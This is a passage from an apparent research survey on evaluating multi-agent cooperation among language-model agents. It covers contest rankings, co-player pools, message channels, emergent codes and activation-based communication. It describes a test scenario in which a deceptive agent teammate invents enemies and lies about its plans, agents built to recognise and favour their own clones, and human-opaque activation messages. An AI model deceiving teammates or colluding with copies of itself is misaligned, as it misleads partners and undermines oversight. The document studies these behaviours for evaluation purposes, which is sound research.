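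| fluffyagent | Work out the rules and players, then ask for advice based on game theory | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | Consider each player's state of mind and avoid risk | 3 | 4 |
| cgcal | Look for common ground without forgetting its own profit | 4 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | Rate the possible loss from each action and choose the smallest | 5 | 3 |
| rational_agent | The organisers' baseline | 16 | 5 |

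The agent that ranked first when paired with the organisers' co-players came last when paired with the other finalists. Three other ranking methods put it fourth in the final and the baseline last, but all of them agree on the top three.

Ranks on the held-out scenarios were less stable. The eventual winner came anywhere from second to 13th, depending on how the organisers combined the results. Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents were strongest across all ranking methods, but their rankings of the full field do not support this.

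Some teams again tried to recognise copies of their own agent. One entry included a way to detect its "clones" so that they could cooperate, and another switched strategy depending on whether such allies were present. They finished 20th and 23rd by Elo, so the approach that worked in Melting Pot did not succeed here. Copies may be harder to recognise through conversation than through a fixed sequence of moves.

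Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the development scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues give no figure for this drop. They suggest that teams had fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios, which is plausible because teams could submit a new version every day and see its score. But scores could also have dropped without overfitting, either because the evaluation added uncooperative co-players or because, as some participants complained, the organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest.

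### How far the Concordia results apply to other models

The average of 0.426 comes from 25 harnesses built around one small model from 2024. Agents got distracted from their goals and sometimes said one thing and did another. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the model itself. Small models also did far worse than the best ones in GovSim. The leading models of late 2026 would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they might not score higher, since newer models defected more in CoopEval's single games.

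The score is also hard to interpret. The highest possible score may be impossible to reach with stubborn co-players, and no humans played, so nobody knows what a skilled player would score. Mistakes by the game master may also have lowered agents' scores. All 14 scenarios were in text, so they don't test how agents coordinate when they have to watch what a partner does.

The contest is better evidence about methods than about language models in general. It shows that most teams could not improve much on a baseline by changing the harness alone, and that an agent's rank can change with its partners. Smith and colleagues released the code and the submitted agents, so other researchers could run the same entries with a newer model. If scores rose sharply and the ranking changed, that would suggest that much of the original result was due to Gemma 2. If agents still did badly where they had to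 persuade others, there would be much stronger evidence that language models in general are weak at persuasion.

### Specifying the pool of co-players

A score with unfamiliar partners means little unless readers know who the partners were. There are four main kinds, and each requires different information.

Scripted co-players cost little to run and are exactly repeatable. The Melting Pot contest's descriptions of them are a good example to follow, because a reader can work out the best response from a description such as "cooperates until someone has defected on it twice". Scripts are less suitable for open conversation because they cannot answer questions their designer did not foresee. Testers should publish the scripts' code and include both partners that adapt and partners that do not, since testing with only one kind can reverse a ranking.

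Learned co-players can handle more complicated environments. Leibo and colleagues chose how each co-player should behave, then trained it with rewards for that behaviour. One, for example, cleans the river only when others do. The researchers ran each candidate for 10 to 30 games with other players and rejected any that did not behave as intended. Testers should report these checks and keep the trained networks, because retraining with the same method may produce a partner with different conventions, as it did in Hanabi.

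It also helps to know the best result any agent could achieve with a given partner. Leibo and colleagues estimated this by training an agent directly in the test scenario, but some of these agents did worse than agents that hadn't been trained in it. *JaxAHT* likewise finds that training from scratch underestimates the best achievable result. An estimate made this way may therefore be too low and make the focal agent look better than it is.

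Language models can talk freely as partners, but their behaviour depends on the exact version, prompt, harness and sampling settings, so a name such as "GPT-5" is not enough to identify one. Companies withdraw old versions, so a pool should include some models whose weights anyone can download and keep. It is better to choose models from several developers than from one. Testers can also mix models within a team, as *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) does.

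For human partners, testers should report how many people took part, how well they knew the task, what they knew about the agent and whether they had played with it before. Hu and colleagues' procedure of alternating the order and reusing the same decks is worth copying, because people improve with practice and some decks are harder than others.

Whatever the pool contains, some partners should stay hidden until the final test. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests new partners and new kitchen layouts separately in a version of Overcooked. The Concordia contest changed the stories and the co-players together, which is one reason why its drop in scores is hard to explain. Four conditions would separate the two:

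| | Familiar partners | New partners |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar environment | Baseline | Effect of new partners |
| New environment | Effect of new environment | Effect of both together |

In the door test, a pool might contain a script that sends its digits at once, a script that sends them only when asked, two open language models from different developers, and ten people who have never seen the task. Suppose an agent opens the door in every run with the first script but in only 20% of runs with the second. Its average over the two is 60%, but the separate results suggest that it seldom asks for the digits.

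## How to add a language channel to a multi-agent environment

Many environments for testing cooperation predate language models. They send each agent a list of numbers and receive a number that stands for an action. To let a language model play, a designer has to write two adapters, one that turns the numbers into text and one that turns the model's text into an action. If the agents need to talk to each other, the designer also has to decide how to deliver their messages.

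Sol and Najjaran (2026), in *SMAC-Talk*, did all this for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard environment for multi-agent reinforcement learning. A team of soldiers, each with its own agent, fights a team that the game controls. One time step works as follows:

1. The game produces numbers for each soldier, covering only what that soldier can see.
2. The first adapter turns them into text and adds any messages that visible allies sent in the previous step.
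3. The harness adds instructions and sometimes a record of earlier steps. The language model replies with an action and a message.
4. The second adapter checks the action and converts it into the game's own code.
5. The game carries out all the actions, and the messages wait for the next step.

### From numbers to text and back

In Sol and Najjaran's sample observation, a soldier stands at (14.9, 14.9) and can see 10 units away and shoot 6 units. The text lists six enemies and nine allies. One line places enemy 5 at (9.8, 21.1), to the northwest, 8.0 units away and out of range. The text ends with the valid actions, which are to stop or to move in one of four directions.

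The adapter here calculates the distance from the coordinates. The model could do this itself, but then the test would partly measure arithmetic. An adapter that also recommended a target would be making the agent's decision for it. A sensible limit is to state what the numbers imply about the situation and leave the choice of action to the model. The text should also contain the same information as the numbers, or comparisons with trained agents will be unfair.

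Small differences in the text that agents receive can change their scores a lot. ALEM, the environment in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, is a survival game in which three agents gather resources, make tools and fight. Some tasks require them to act together. Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the available coordination reward when it received only the full rules of the game on which ALEM is based. It earned 8.8% when it also received the rules for cooperating and cues about particular targets during play.

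When converting a model's replies into actions, the adapter has to handle replies that make no sense or break the rules. SMAC-Talk replaces such an action with "stop" and logs the error. The game can then continue, but a soldier ordered to shoot an enemy just out of range stands still, just as it would if the model had chosen "stop". With one harness, the smallest model produced invalid actions 26% to 28% of the time when it could not send messages. Sol and Najjaran acknowledge that replacing invalid actions may hide the ability of models that reason well but format their answers badly.

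An alternative is to explain the mistake to the agent. In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024), language models searched a set of rooms for bombs. If an agent tried to inspect a bomb that was not there, the adapter returned a message saying so. Such feedback helps the agent correct itself, but it can also reveal information about the environment. The designer has to decide whether a correction uses up a turn, and should report the error rate either way.

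### Choices about the message channel

Sol and Najjaran deliver a message only to allies who can see the sender. This stops a soldier from learning about the whole map at once, but it makes messages less useful. Soldiers close enough to hear each other often see the same enemies, and a soldier separated from its team hears nothing. News can still spread if allies pass it on. If four soldiers stand in a line, each 8 units from the next, a warning from one end takes three steps to reach the other.

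Other channels let agents write to one recipient, to everyone, or to a shared file. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these three on tasks where each agent holds part of the data, such as finding the largest number in all the agents' lists. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a success rate of 40% when it wrote to everyone and 32% with shared files. GPT-OSS-120B did better writing to single recipients (20%) than to everyone (14%). A ranking of models may therefore depend on the channel, so testers should try more than one if resources allow.

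The delay matters most when agents must act at the same moment. In SMAC-Talk, a message like "shoot enemy 4 now" arrives one step late, so the sender has to plan ahead and name a later step. The designer could instead let agents exchange messages before each action, as *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) did with small trained networks. With language models, this normally means running each model twice per step.

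Long messages are expensive because every recipient has to read them. If ten agents each send 50 words to all the others, each agent receives 450 words per step, or 3,600 over eight steps. Very short messages, on the other hand, may be unclear. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes this trade-off for a yes/no message with the formula

γ(m) = 1 − 2ε(m)

where m is the message's length, ε is the probability that the recipient gets the opposite answer, and γ is the channel's reliability. Suppose a sender is right 75% of the time and the recipient misreads 10% of messages. The recipient then ends up with the right answer 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. A tester can estimate ε by having one model write messages of a fixed length and another decode them.

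Even a clear message may not be worth reading. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a message's value as the improvement in the recipient's next decision minus the burden of handling the message. Counting messages does not measure this value. In *CalBench* (2026), a scheduling benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the most messages in one set of games but did not find the lowest-cost schedules. However, the models' averages ranged only from 2.96 to 3.46 messages, so the comparison could hardly have shown a benefit from sending many more. Message length is also a poor measure of effort, because *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that it varied with the type of game and the language.

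A fixed vocabulary is easier to analyse than free text, but it may leave out something the agents need. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements: the format can carry the necessary information, the sender selects it, and the recipient uses it. Suppose two agents each see one coin and must say whether the coins match. If they can only report how likely a match seems, both will always report 50%, so even skilled agents can only guess. With free text, each can say what it sees. A tester should therefore check that a perfect player could solve the task through the channel before attributing a failure to the agents.

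Promises in SMAC-Talk are not binding, so an agent can announce that it will attack enemy 4 and then walk away. To make promises binding, the designer would need to give them a fixed form, such as "COMMIT: attack enemy 4", and have the adapter reject any other action in the next step. The test would then measure whether agents make good commitments, but it would no longer measure whether they keep their word or judge correctly whom to trust. Binding promises can also do harm if the situation changes before the agent acts.

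Finally, the designer has to decide how much history the harness keeps. Agents in SMAC-Talk see either no history or the last two steps, depending on the harness, so they have little chance to discover that a teammate's earlier warnings were false. ALEM's harness keeps eight steps of observations and actions, plus private notes. Without the notes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of the coordination reward fell from 17.5% to 13.1%, but Gemma's hardly changed. Gemini had used the notes mostly to plan ahead, while Gemma often just recorded its current position and status.

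### Did messages help in SMAC-Talk?

SMAC-Talk has eight scenarios. Teams of five or ten soldiers fight an equally large enemy team under four conditions: no messages, free messages, a deceptive teammate that the others have been warned about, and a deceptive teammate without a warning. Sol and Najjaran tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 with three harnesses. In the first, the model must answer immediately. In the second, it must follow tactical rules and fill in a fixed form before acting. In the third, it can reason freely, using up to 1,024 tokens. They ran each combination for 100 episodes.

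With free reasoning, the largest model (Qwen3.5-122B) won 38% of five-a-side battles without messages and only 25% with them. The standard error of this difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one experiment to the next, is

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The drop of 13 points is therefore two standard errors. If messages made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 5% of the time. The study contains 24 such comparisons (four models, three harnesses and two team sizes), so chance alone should produce about one. On its own, the drop from 38% to 25% is weak evidence that messages did harm.

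The table shows each harness's average win rate across the four models and two team sizes, calculated from Sol and Najjaran's figures.

| Harness | Without messages | With messages | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 15.5% | 19.5% | +4.0 (1.9) |
| Fixed form | 8.6% | 3.9% | −4.8 (1.2) |
| Free reasoning | 28.5% | 22.0% | −6.5 (2.1) |

Sol and Najjaran report "modest and variable benefits from communication" with free reasoning, and say that communication hurt results only with the fixed form. But win rates with free reasoning fell in six of the eight comparisons and rose in only one. The game's own reward, which also counts damage and kills, gives their view some support. With free reasoning, it rose slightly on average, from 12.4 to 12.8, mainly because of the 9-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, win rate and reward both fell at both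 team sizes.

Nobody has established why messages lowered the win rates. Invalid actions cannot explain the drop in the largest model's win rate with free reasoning, because they made up less than 1% of its actions with or without messages. The agents may have used part of their limited reasoning on messages that added little to what they could already see. A tester could check this by raising the reasoning limit, or by making some enemies visible to only one soldier.

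ALEM produced the opposite result. Removing messages on the hardest setting reduced the share of the coordination reward from 17.5% to 5.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 8.8% to 3.8% for Gemma 4 31B. Their scores on the game's other tasks changed much less. Many of ALEM's joint tasks require agents to act on the same object in the same step or within a short time of each other, which is hard to arrange without talking. In SMAC-Talk, a soldier that shoots the nearest enemy helps its team even if the agents haven't agreed on a target. The models tested also differed, but a language channel can only improve results if agents in the environment have something useful to tell each other.

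### A deceptive teammate

In the deception scenarios, an extra soldier joins the team, never attacks, and tries to mislead its allies. Its instructions suggest inventing enemies, recommending bad moves and lying about its own plans, all in the style of the honest messages. It is not allowed to deliberately block its allies or tell them to ignore their prompts. These rules keep the test focused on how well agents judge claims, which is a separate problem from whether they obey commands hidden in a message.

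The table gives win rates with free reasoning.

| Model size (parameters) | Five soldiers, warned | Five soldiers, not warned | Ten soldiers, warned | Ten soldiers, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14% | 25% | 21% | 10% |
| 9 billion | 38% | 29% | 26% | 18% |
| 27 billion | 43% | 20% | 30% | 16% |
| 122 billion | 41% | 10% | 26% | 13% |

The largest model's gap of 31 points with five soldiers is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sol and Najjaran conclude that larger models are better at discounting unreliable messages. But warned agents may have ignored everyone, which would have hurt them little in a game where honest messages did not raise win rates for agents that reason freely. To find out whether agents can tell good claims from bad ones, a tester would have to include an honest teammate with information the others need.

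In the five-soldier battles, the win rate without a warning also fell, from 29% with the second-smallest model to 10% with the largest. The deceiver seems to have run on the same model as its teammates, so larger models may have faced a better deceiver. Using the same deceiver for every model would separate the effect of the teammates' model from the effect of the deceiver's.

All these results come from one family of models fighting the game's weakest opponent. No combination won even half of its battles, so poor tactics probably account for much of the score.

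### Codes that emerge in training

Before language models, researchers usually gave agents a set of meaningless symbols and let them develop their own code while learning the task. *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (Wolff, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) did this with a version of Pong in which two players who cannot see each other must keep two balls from hitting a wall. At each step, each player sends one to three symbols from a set of three, and the other reads them one step later. Pairs without messages levelled off at a reward of about 25, while pairs with messages exceeded 100.

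In a second game, about collecting objects before they disappear, longer messages slowed learning. Four symbols allow only four messages of length one, but 256 of length four. At the end of training, episodes lasted 231 steps on average with one symbol per message and only 99 with four. Replacing the one-symbol messages with noise cut the average from 231 steps to 47, so the players were relying on the messages.

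People cannot read such a code directly. Wolff and colleagues suspected that the Pong players were telling each other who was higher up, and trained a classifier to predict this from the messages. It was right 68% to 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. When they also gave the classifier what one player saw, its accuracy rose to around 90%, so the meaning of a symbol may depend on the situation.

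Emergent codes also work badly between agents that haven't trained together, for the same reason as the private hint conventions in Hanabi. Toquebiau and colleagues assembled teams of four from agents from separate training runs. Agents with emergent codes succeeded less often as teams mixed more runs.

### Learned messages tied to human language

Li and colleagues tried to keep the efficiency of a learned code while making it readable. They first had teams of GPT-4 agents play each task and recorded what they wrote in each situation. They then converted each sentence into a vector of 256 numbers that represents its meaning. Finally, they trained small networks to play the same tasks and send vectors of the same length, using the combined loss

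L = L_RL + λ Σ (1 − cos(c, r))

The first term rewards success at the task. In the second, c is the agent's message, r is the vector of GPT-4's sentence for the same observation and action, and the cosine is 1 when c and r point in the same direction. The weight λ balances the two terms. If it is too high, the agents imitate GPT-4's sentences but play badly, and if it is too low, their messages drift away from human language.

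To read a message, a program looks up the recorded sentence whose vector is closest to the message's. This sentence is always fluent, but it may be false. In a test on locations the agents had not seen in training, the program translated one message for prey at (1,1) as a plan to meet at (1,0). The messages for the other three locations were correct.

Li and colleagues also put two trained agents in a team with a GPT-4 agent they had never interacted with. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better. Each figure comes from 24 episodes.

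| Partners of the GPT-4 agent | Hunting, short sight | Hunting, no sight | Bomb search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with messages tied to language | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Agents with a learned code not tied to language | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Agents without messages | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

Agents whose messages were tied to language seemed to do better than agents using an ordinary learned code in the two hunting tasks, and worse in the bomb search. But results varied so much between episodes that none of these three differences exceeds about one and a half standard errors. The agents with language-tied messages did clearly better than agents without messages in two of the three tasks. This is some evidence that they can work with a stranger, but weak evidence that the link to human language is the reason.

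Toquebiau and colleagues taught agents a small language with fixed words. A hand-written program describes what an agent sees in phrases such as "Prey North", and the agent learns to produce and understand these descriptions while it learns the task. These agents outperformed agents that developed their own codes in all five tasks, and their messages averaged 1.19 words. Learning the language improved play even when the agents could not send messages, apparently because it taught them which features of the scene mattered.

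A person can also talk to these agents. When the researchers inserted a message that prey was to the north, an agent became more likely to move north, although the effect was less clear for west. Success fell only moderately when they mixed agents from different training runs, but those agents had all learned the same dictionary and differed only in their habits. The agents also cannot express anything the designers left out of the language, such as a request to wait or an offer to take the left-hand target.

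The same experiment included a version of Li and colleagues' method, which lost about as much performance with unfamiliar partners as ordinary emergent codes did. This is evidence against the method, but it isn't decisive, because Toquebiau and colleagues tested their own version, which used messages of 4 numbers instead of 256.

| Type of message | Can people read it? | Does it work with strangers? |
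|---|---|---|
| Emergent code | Only partly, after statistical analysis | Poorly, because each training run may produce a different code |
| Vectors tied to human sentences | Approximately, through the closest recorded sentence | Mixed results |
| Small fixed language | Yes, but it covers only what the designers foresaw | Fairly well, if the stranger knows the same language |
| Free text between language models | Yes, though it may be false or vague | Any partner that reads the language can take part |

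Free text takes more computation, since one model has to write every word and another has to read it. Some developers therefore let language models exchange their internal numbers instead. *Beyond tokens* (2026) counts more than fifteen methods for doing this and notes that the messages are opaque to humans and depend on how the models are built. Such a channel has the main drawbacks of emergent codes. A tester cannot read the log to see which agent withheld what information, and a partner built differently may be unable to use the channel.

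## Keeping environments usable by later kinds of agent

Environments often stay in use longer than the kind of agent they were designed for. The StarCraft challenge suited trained networks and needed two adapters before language models could play it. Environments written for language models may cause the same problem later, for instance with agents that send each other vectors instead of sentences. If testers change an environment so that a new kind of agent can use it, the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

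### How an environment becomes closed

The most obvious barrier is an environment that accepts only text. If the door test stores the whole situation as a paragraph, which a program edits after each turn, an agent that works with images or numbers cannot take part. The designer can avoid this by separating the rules from the interfaces. One program holds the state of the door, the notes and the keypad, and works out the effect of each action. Other programs translate that state into text, numbers or a picture. The drawback is that somebody has to build every interface and check, after every change to the rules, that they all still give the same information.

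*MOSAIC* (Mousa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does something similar for the players. Trained networks, language models, models that read images, and people all connect through the same few commands, such as "reset" and "step". In one sample set-up, a trained network and GPT-4o play two-a-side football against another trained network and a player that moves at random. The paper surveys 23 earlier frameworks and finds none that could run all these kinds of player side by side under the same random seeds. According to MOSAIC's *Melting Pot* guide, the platform also offers Melting Pot's environments, with up to 16 agents. However, the paper lists no command for passing messages between players and reports no results on how well mixed teams cooperate.

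Fixing the model or the harness also shuts later kinds of agent out of a test. The Concordia contest, for example, tied its results to one small model. A designer can run two tracks, a fixed one that keeps Concordia's rule that everyone uses the same model, and an open one that accepts any agent whose developers report the model, the harness and the cost. This takes about twice as many runs, and an agent may win the open track only because its developers spent the most.

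Concordia's game master is a language model, so a new version could change what happens in the world even if the agents stayed the same. If a language model also judges the results, a new version of it could change the scores. Designers can avoid this by choosing a model with downloadable weights and keeping that version, but a judge from 2024 may misunderstand the plans of a much stronger agent. When a change becomes unavoidable, testers can run the same reference agents under both versions. If their average rises from 0.43 to 0.50, a new agent's lead of 0.07 over the old results does not show that it is better. Ordinary code avoids the problem where it can decide the outcome, but it cannot decide whether a plan to distract a guard would work.

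Co-players can also be a barrier. A script that waits for the exact words "SEND DIGITS" will ignore a politely worded question and can't use a vector. Learned co-players have similar limits. The 120 trained networks in alem-world's public collection *Alem RL Baselines*, made for the three-agent survival game ALEM, load only if the number of agents, the message channels and several other settings match those used in training. A designer can instead define a few meanings, such as "request digits" and "give digits", and write a translator for each message format. ACP, an IBM Research protocol described in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), already labels messages this way, for example as "propose", "accept" or "reject". However, a short list of meanings limits what agents can say to the script, and translating free text may require another language model, whose version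 the designer also has to freeze.

Some scores, such as SOTOPIA-TOM's count of deliberate questions, depend on how agents word their messages. Outcomes, such as whether agents enter the right four digits on the keypad, can be scored for any kind of agent. They show less about why agents succeeded or failed, but testers can block or scramble the messages to see whether they affected the outcome. This works whether the messages are sentences or vectors, because nobody has to read them.

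### ALEM's world and its three interfaces

ALEM, a three-player game, is the clearest example of one set of rules with several interfaces. The same program can show each player a picture, an array of numbers or a written description. The players, a forager, a miner and a warrior, have up to 10,000 steps to explore nine levels. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, which came out in June 2026 and has since been revised, presents the game.

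The game has two types of joint task. In a synchronous task, two or three agents act on the same target in the same step. The hard kind fails if an agent tries it alone, while an agent can complete the soft kind alone but the game gives a bonus for joint action. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time. The program reassigns these requirements each episode, so agents cannot memorise which trees need two agents.

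A single number, α, sets the difficulty: 0.3 for Easy, 0.6 for Medium and 0.9 for Hard. Two of its effects are

Success rate outside an agent's own role = 1 − α

Longest time for a handover = max(6, ⌈24(1 − α)⌉) steps

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. On Easy, a warrior who tries to make a pickaxe, which is the miner's job, succeeds 70% of the time, and a handover can take up to 17 steps. On Hard, these figures fall to 10% and 6 steps. A higher α also makes it more likely that a task needs all three agents. The map and the number of joint tasks stay the same, so neither can explain a lower score on Hard.

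The researchers tested 13 language models, each in a team of its own copies, and four multi-agent reinforcement learning methods. They scored ordinary progress (base) and joint tasks (coordination) separately, each as a percentage of the maximum reward. The table shows results on Hard.

| Agents | Base | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
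| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Average of the 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Best trained agents, 100 million steps | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| Best trained agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |

GPT-5.4 had the second-best base score of the language models but coordinated worse than Gemma 4 26B, even though 38% of Gemma 4 26B's replies on Hard contained no valid action. The difference is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 handed resources to its teammates more often than any other model, but this kind of help doesn't need precise timing. This is good evidence that a model can play a game competently and still coordinate badly in it.

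Gemini matched the trained agents on coordination without any practice in ALEM, but its score comes from ten episodes and has a 95% confidence interval of 13.5% to 21.5%. The totals were similar, but only Gemini earned any of the reward for joint construction (7%), which requires a long series of preparations.

The trained agents' coordination score fell from 22.0% on Easy to 17.6% on Hard, while the language models' average barely changed, going from 6.6% to 6.9%. The researchers suggest that most of the language models coordinate too rarely for the difficulty setting to matter. They tested no Claude models, and several developers have since released stronger models.

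To check how much of the difficulty comes from having teammates, the researchers compared Gemma 4 31B's base score in four versions of the world. It scored 12.8% alone, 11.4% with teammates, 10.1% when roles also mattered, and 7.3% in the full game on Hard. In another experiment on the full game, it scored 10.1% when the prompt left out the rules and cues for joint tasks. Some of the drop from 10.1% to 7.3% may therefore reflect time that agents spent on joint tasks, rather than harm done by the tasks themselves.

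### Ablations, mixed teams and human players

The researchers also removed parts of the harness one at a time, again on Hard. Each cell gives the coordination score, then the base score.

| Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.5%, 13.8% | 8.8%, 7.3% |
| No messages | 5.3%, 11.6% | 3.8%, 8.3% |
| No private notes | 13.1%, 13.6% | 8.6%, 8.6% |
| Less reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 9.7%, 10.3% | 5.5%, 4.6% |

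Removing the reasoning step was the only change that lowered both scores for both models. The result understates how much Gemma relies on reasoning, because without that step it wrote notes about 50% longer and used them to work out its moves.

To compare how the two models used the harness, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash label a sample of the models' messages, notes and reasoning. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning contained a plan, its notes or message also contained one 89% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemma. A plan that stays in the reasoning is lost at the next step, and teammates never see it. The labels should be read with some caution because the researchers did not measure their agreement with human judgement, and Gemini 3 Flash belongs to the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A separate search for question marks found questions in fewer than 2% of each model's messages.

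Two mixed teams scored close to the average of what their members scored when teamed with copies of themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B had total scores of 15.4%, 8.6% and 8.0% with copies, an average of 10.7%, and together they scored 0.1 points below that average. The other team, made up of three different Gemma models, scored 0.1 points above its average. The researchers conclude that adding a stronger model is not enough to improve a team's score.

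The paper defines the score in two ways, and what the result shows about cooperation with strangers depends on which one the researchers used. In the main text, the score is the average of the three players' own rewards. If they used that definition, each model may have played just as well with strangers as with copies of itself. In an appendix, the score counts each achievement once, whichever player unlocks it. If they used that one, the result shows mainly that three copies of Gemini achieve more than one Gemini with two weaker partners.

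For a human comparison, three of the researchers shared a keyboard and talked while they played one session on Easy and one on Hard. All three players died after 478 steps on Easy, but they were all alive when the researchers stopped the Hard session after 455 steps. Two short sessions by the game's designers cannot serve as a human baseline, but they show that people can use the same rules through a fourth interface. The researchers also wrote a program that sees the whole world and controls all three players, to check how much of the maximum reward is attainable.

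### Are the interfaces equivalent?

The comparison between Gemini and the trained agents is fair only if their interfaces give them similar information and ways to act. The rules and cues raised Gemma 4 31B's coordination score in an experiment that tested three amounts of information, all on Hard.

| Information in the text | Base | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and names of achievements | 7.1% | 1.8% |
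| Also a guide to survival, roles and crafting | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Also the coordination rules and cues about visible targets | 7.3% | 8.8% |

The experiment introduced the rules and the cues together, so it does not show which of them helped. This matters because the other interfaces also include cues. In the picture, a border and a number show how many agents a target needs, and a timer shows how long a handover stays open. A text version without cues would therefore give language models less information than other agents get.

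The written rules, by contrast, give information that is missing from both the picture and the array of numbers. Trained agents have to discover through rewards that two players must stand on different sides of a tree and act together. A language model can read this before its first move but has no chance to practise. The scores of 17.5% and 17.6% therefore compare an agent that was given instructions with one that learned from a billion steps.

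The text may also leave things out. In the paper's sample description, the list of visible objects names one tree, but the coordination cues mention two others, so the list seems to include only some of what is visible. The picture shows the whole area around the player.

Language models and trained agents differ even more in how they send messages. A language model can add a message of up to 400 characters to each action, while trained agents choose from a small set of fixed signals, and sending one appears to use up their action for that step. These differences also make it hard to put a language model and a trained agent on the same team, and the researchers report no such teams. They also did not test models that read images, so they provide little evidence about whether scores obtained through the pixel interface would be comparable.

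A designer can check equivalence more directly by writing a program that tries to rebuild the array of numbers from the text. Anything the program cannot recover is missing from the text. A scripted player can then play the same episodes through each interface, and its scores should be identical. To compare learned behaviour, the designer can have a model that accepts both images and text play both versions. If it scores much worse with images, the cause may be poor image perception rather than the environment, but the two scores are still not interchangeable.

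### Agents that exchange activations

ALEM accepts several kinds of agent but still limits language models to written messages. Some models instead send each other their internal numbers, which researchers call activations. Before a language model writes the next token, it computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which represents the text so far. *From Recursion to Convolution* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning the hidden state h into a probability for every possible token:

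p = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are numbers the model has learned, and softmax converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose an agent's hidden state h gives "left" a probability of 51% and "right" 49%. If the agent writes "left", its partner does not learn how close the decision was, but the partner could learn this if the agent sent h instead.

Text and activations fit the same general description, which *Thought Blocks* (2026) writes as

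Mᵢ = Γᵢ(Sᵢ)

Sᵢ is the state of agent i after it has processed its own input and any incoming message. Γᵢ is the method that turns this state into an outgoing message, Mᵢ. In a text channel, Γᵢ is ordinary writing. In *Thought Blocks*, Γᵢ is a trained component that works with a language model whose weights stay fixed.

The designs differ greatly in message size. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), an agent sends one hidden state, processed by an adapter, for each token it generates, so the message grows with the number of tokens. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) fixes each message at four lists of 128 numbers. The receiver gets the average of all incoming messages, so it cannot easily tell which agent sent what.

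*From Recursion to Convolution* explains that models built differently may have hidden states that differ in length and in what the numbers represent. Such models therefore need a learned mapping to exchange activations. If two agents train a mapping together, they can no longer serve as unfamiliar partners in a test. A tester could instead train each agent's mapping with one set of partners and test it with another.

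Most users of closed models also cannot access activations. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) suggests replacing the hidden state with a vector computed from the model's written answer. This lets a closed model use the channel, but it loses the main advantage of activations because the vector cannot contain anything the answer left out.

A tester can check whether activations add anything to text by comparing text alone with text plus activations. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) does this with a language model that consults a chess engine. The model receives a written summary of the engine's estimates for each move in both versions of the test, and in one version it also receives k vectors derived from the engine's activations. Because the text is the same, a difference in results can be attributed to the vectors and the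 training needed to use them.

An environment that admits such agents needs a message field that states the type of content (text, tokens or vectors) and enforces a size limit in bits. Here are the sizes of five possible messages, before any compression:

| Message | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| One of four fixed signals | 2 |
| 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | about 1,660 |
| 400 characters of plain text, at 8 bits each | 3,200 |
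| Four lists of 128 numbers, at 16 bits each | 8,192 |
| 100 hidden states of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each | 6,553,600 |

Without a limit on message size, an agent could send everything it has seen, and the test would no longer measure whether it can choose what its partner needs. In the door test, two digits have 100 possible values, so 7 bits are enough. Messages of the same size can still carry different amounts of information, because English text is repetitive and many of the numbers in a vector may carry little. Testers should therefore try several limits and report how success changes with the limit.

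The agents' developers need access to the weights, so this channel belongs in a separate track for open models. The environment's rules have to specify whether partners may train together beforehand. The environment should also store every vector so that testers can replay or scramble the messages.

### Agent-to-agent protocols as test interfaces

Agents from different companies are more likely to meet through a protocol, an agreed format for finding each other and exchanging messages. Google introduced one of the best known, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025 and, as *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) recounts, donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. By 2026 it had more than 150 supporting organisations, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes a typical exchange:

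1. One agent publishes a card that lists its skills, provider, security requirements and available interfaces.
2. A second agent, the client, reads the card and selects an interface it can use.
3. The client sends a message with its request.
4. The first agent reports on the state of the task and returns any finished output.

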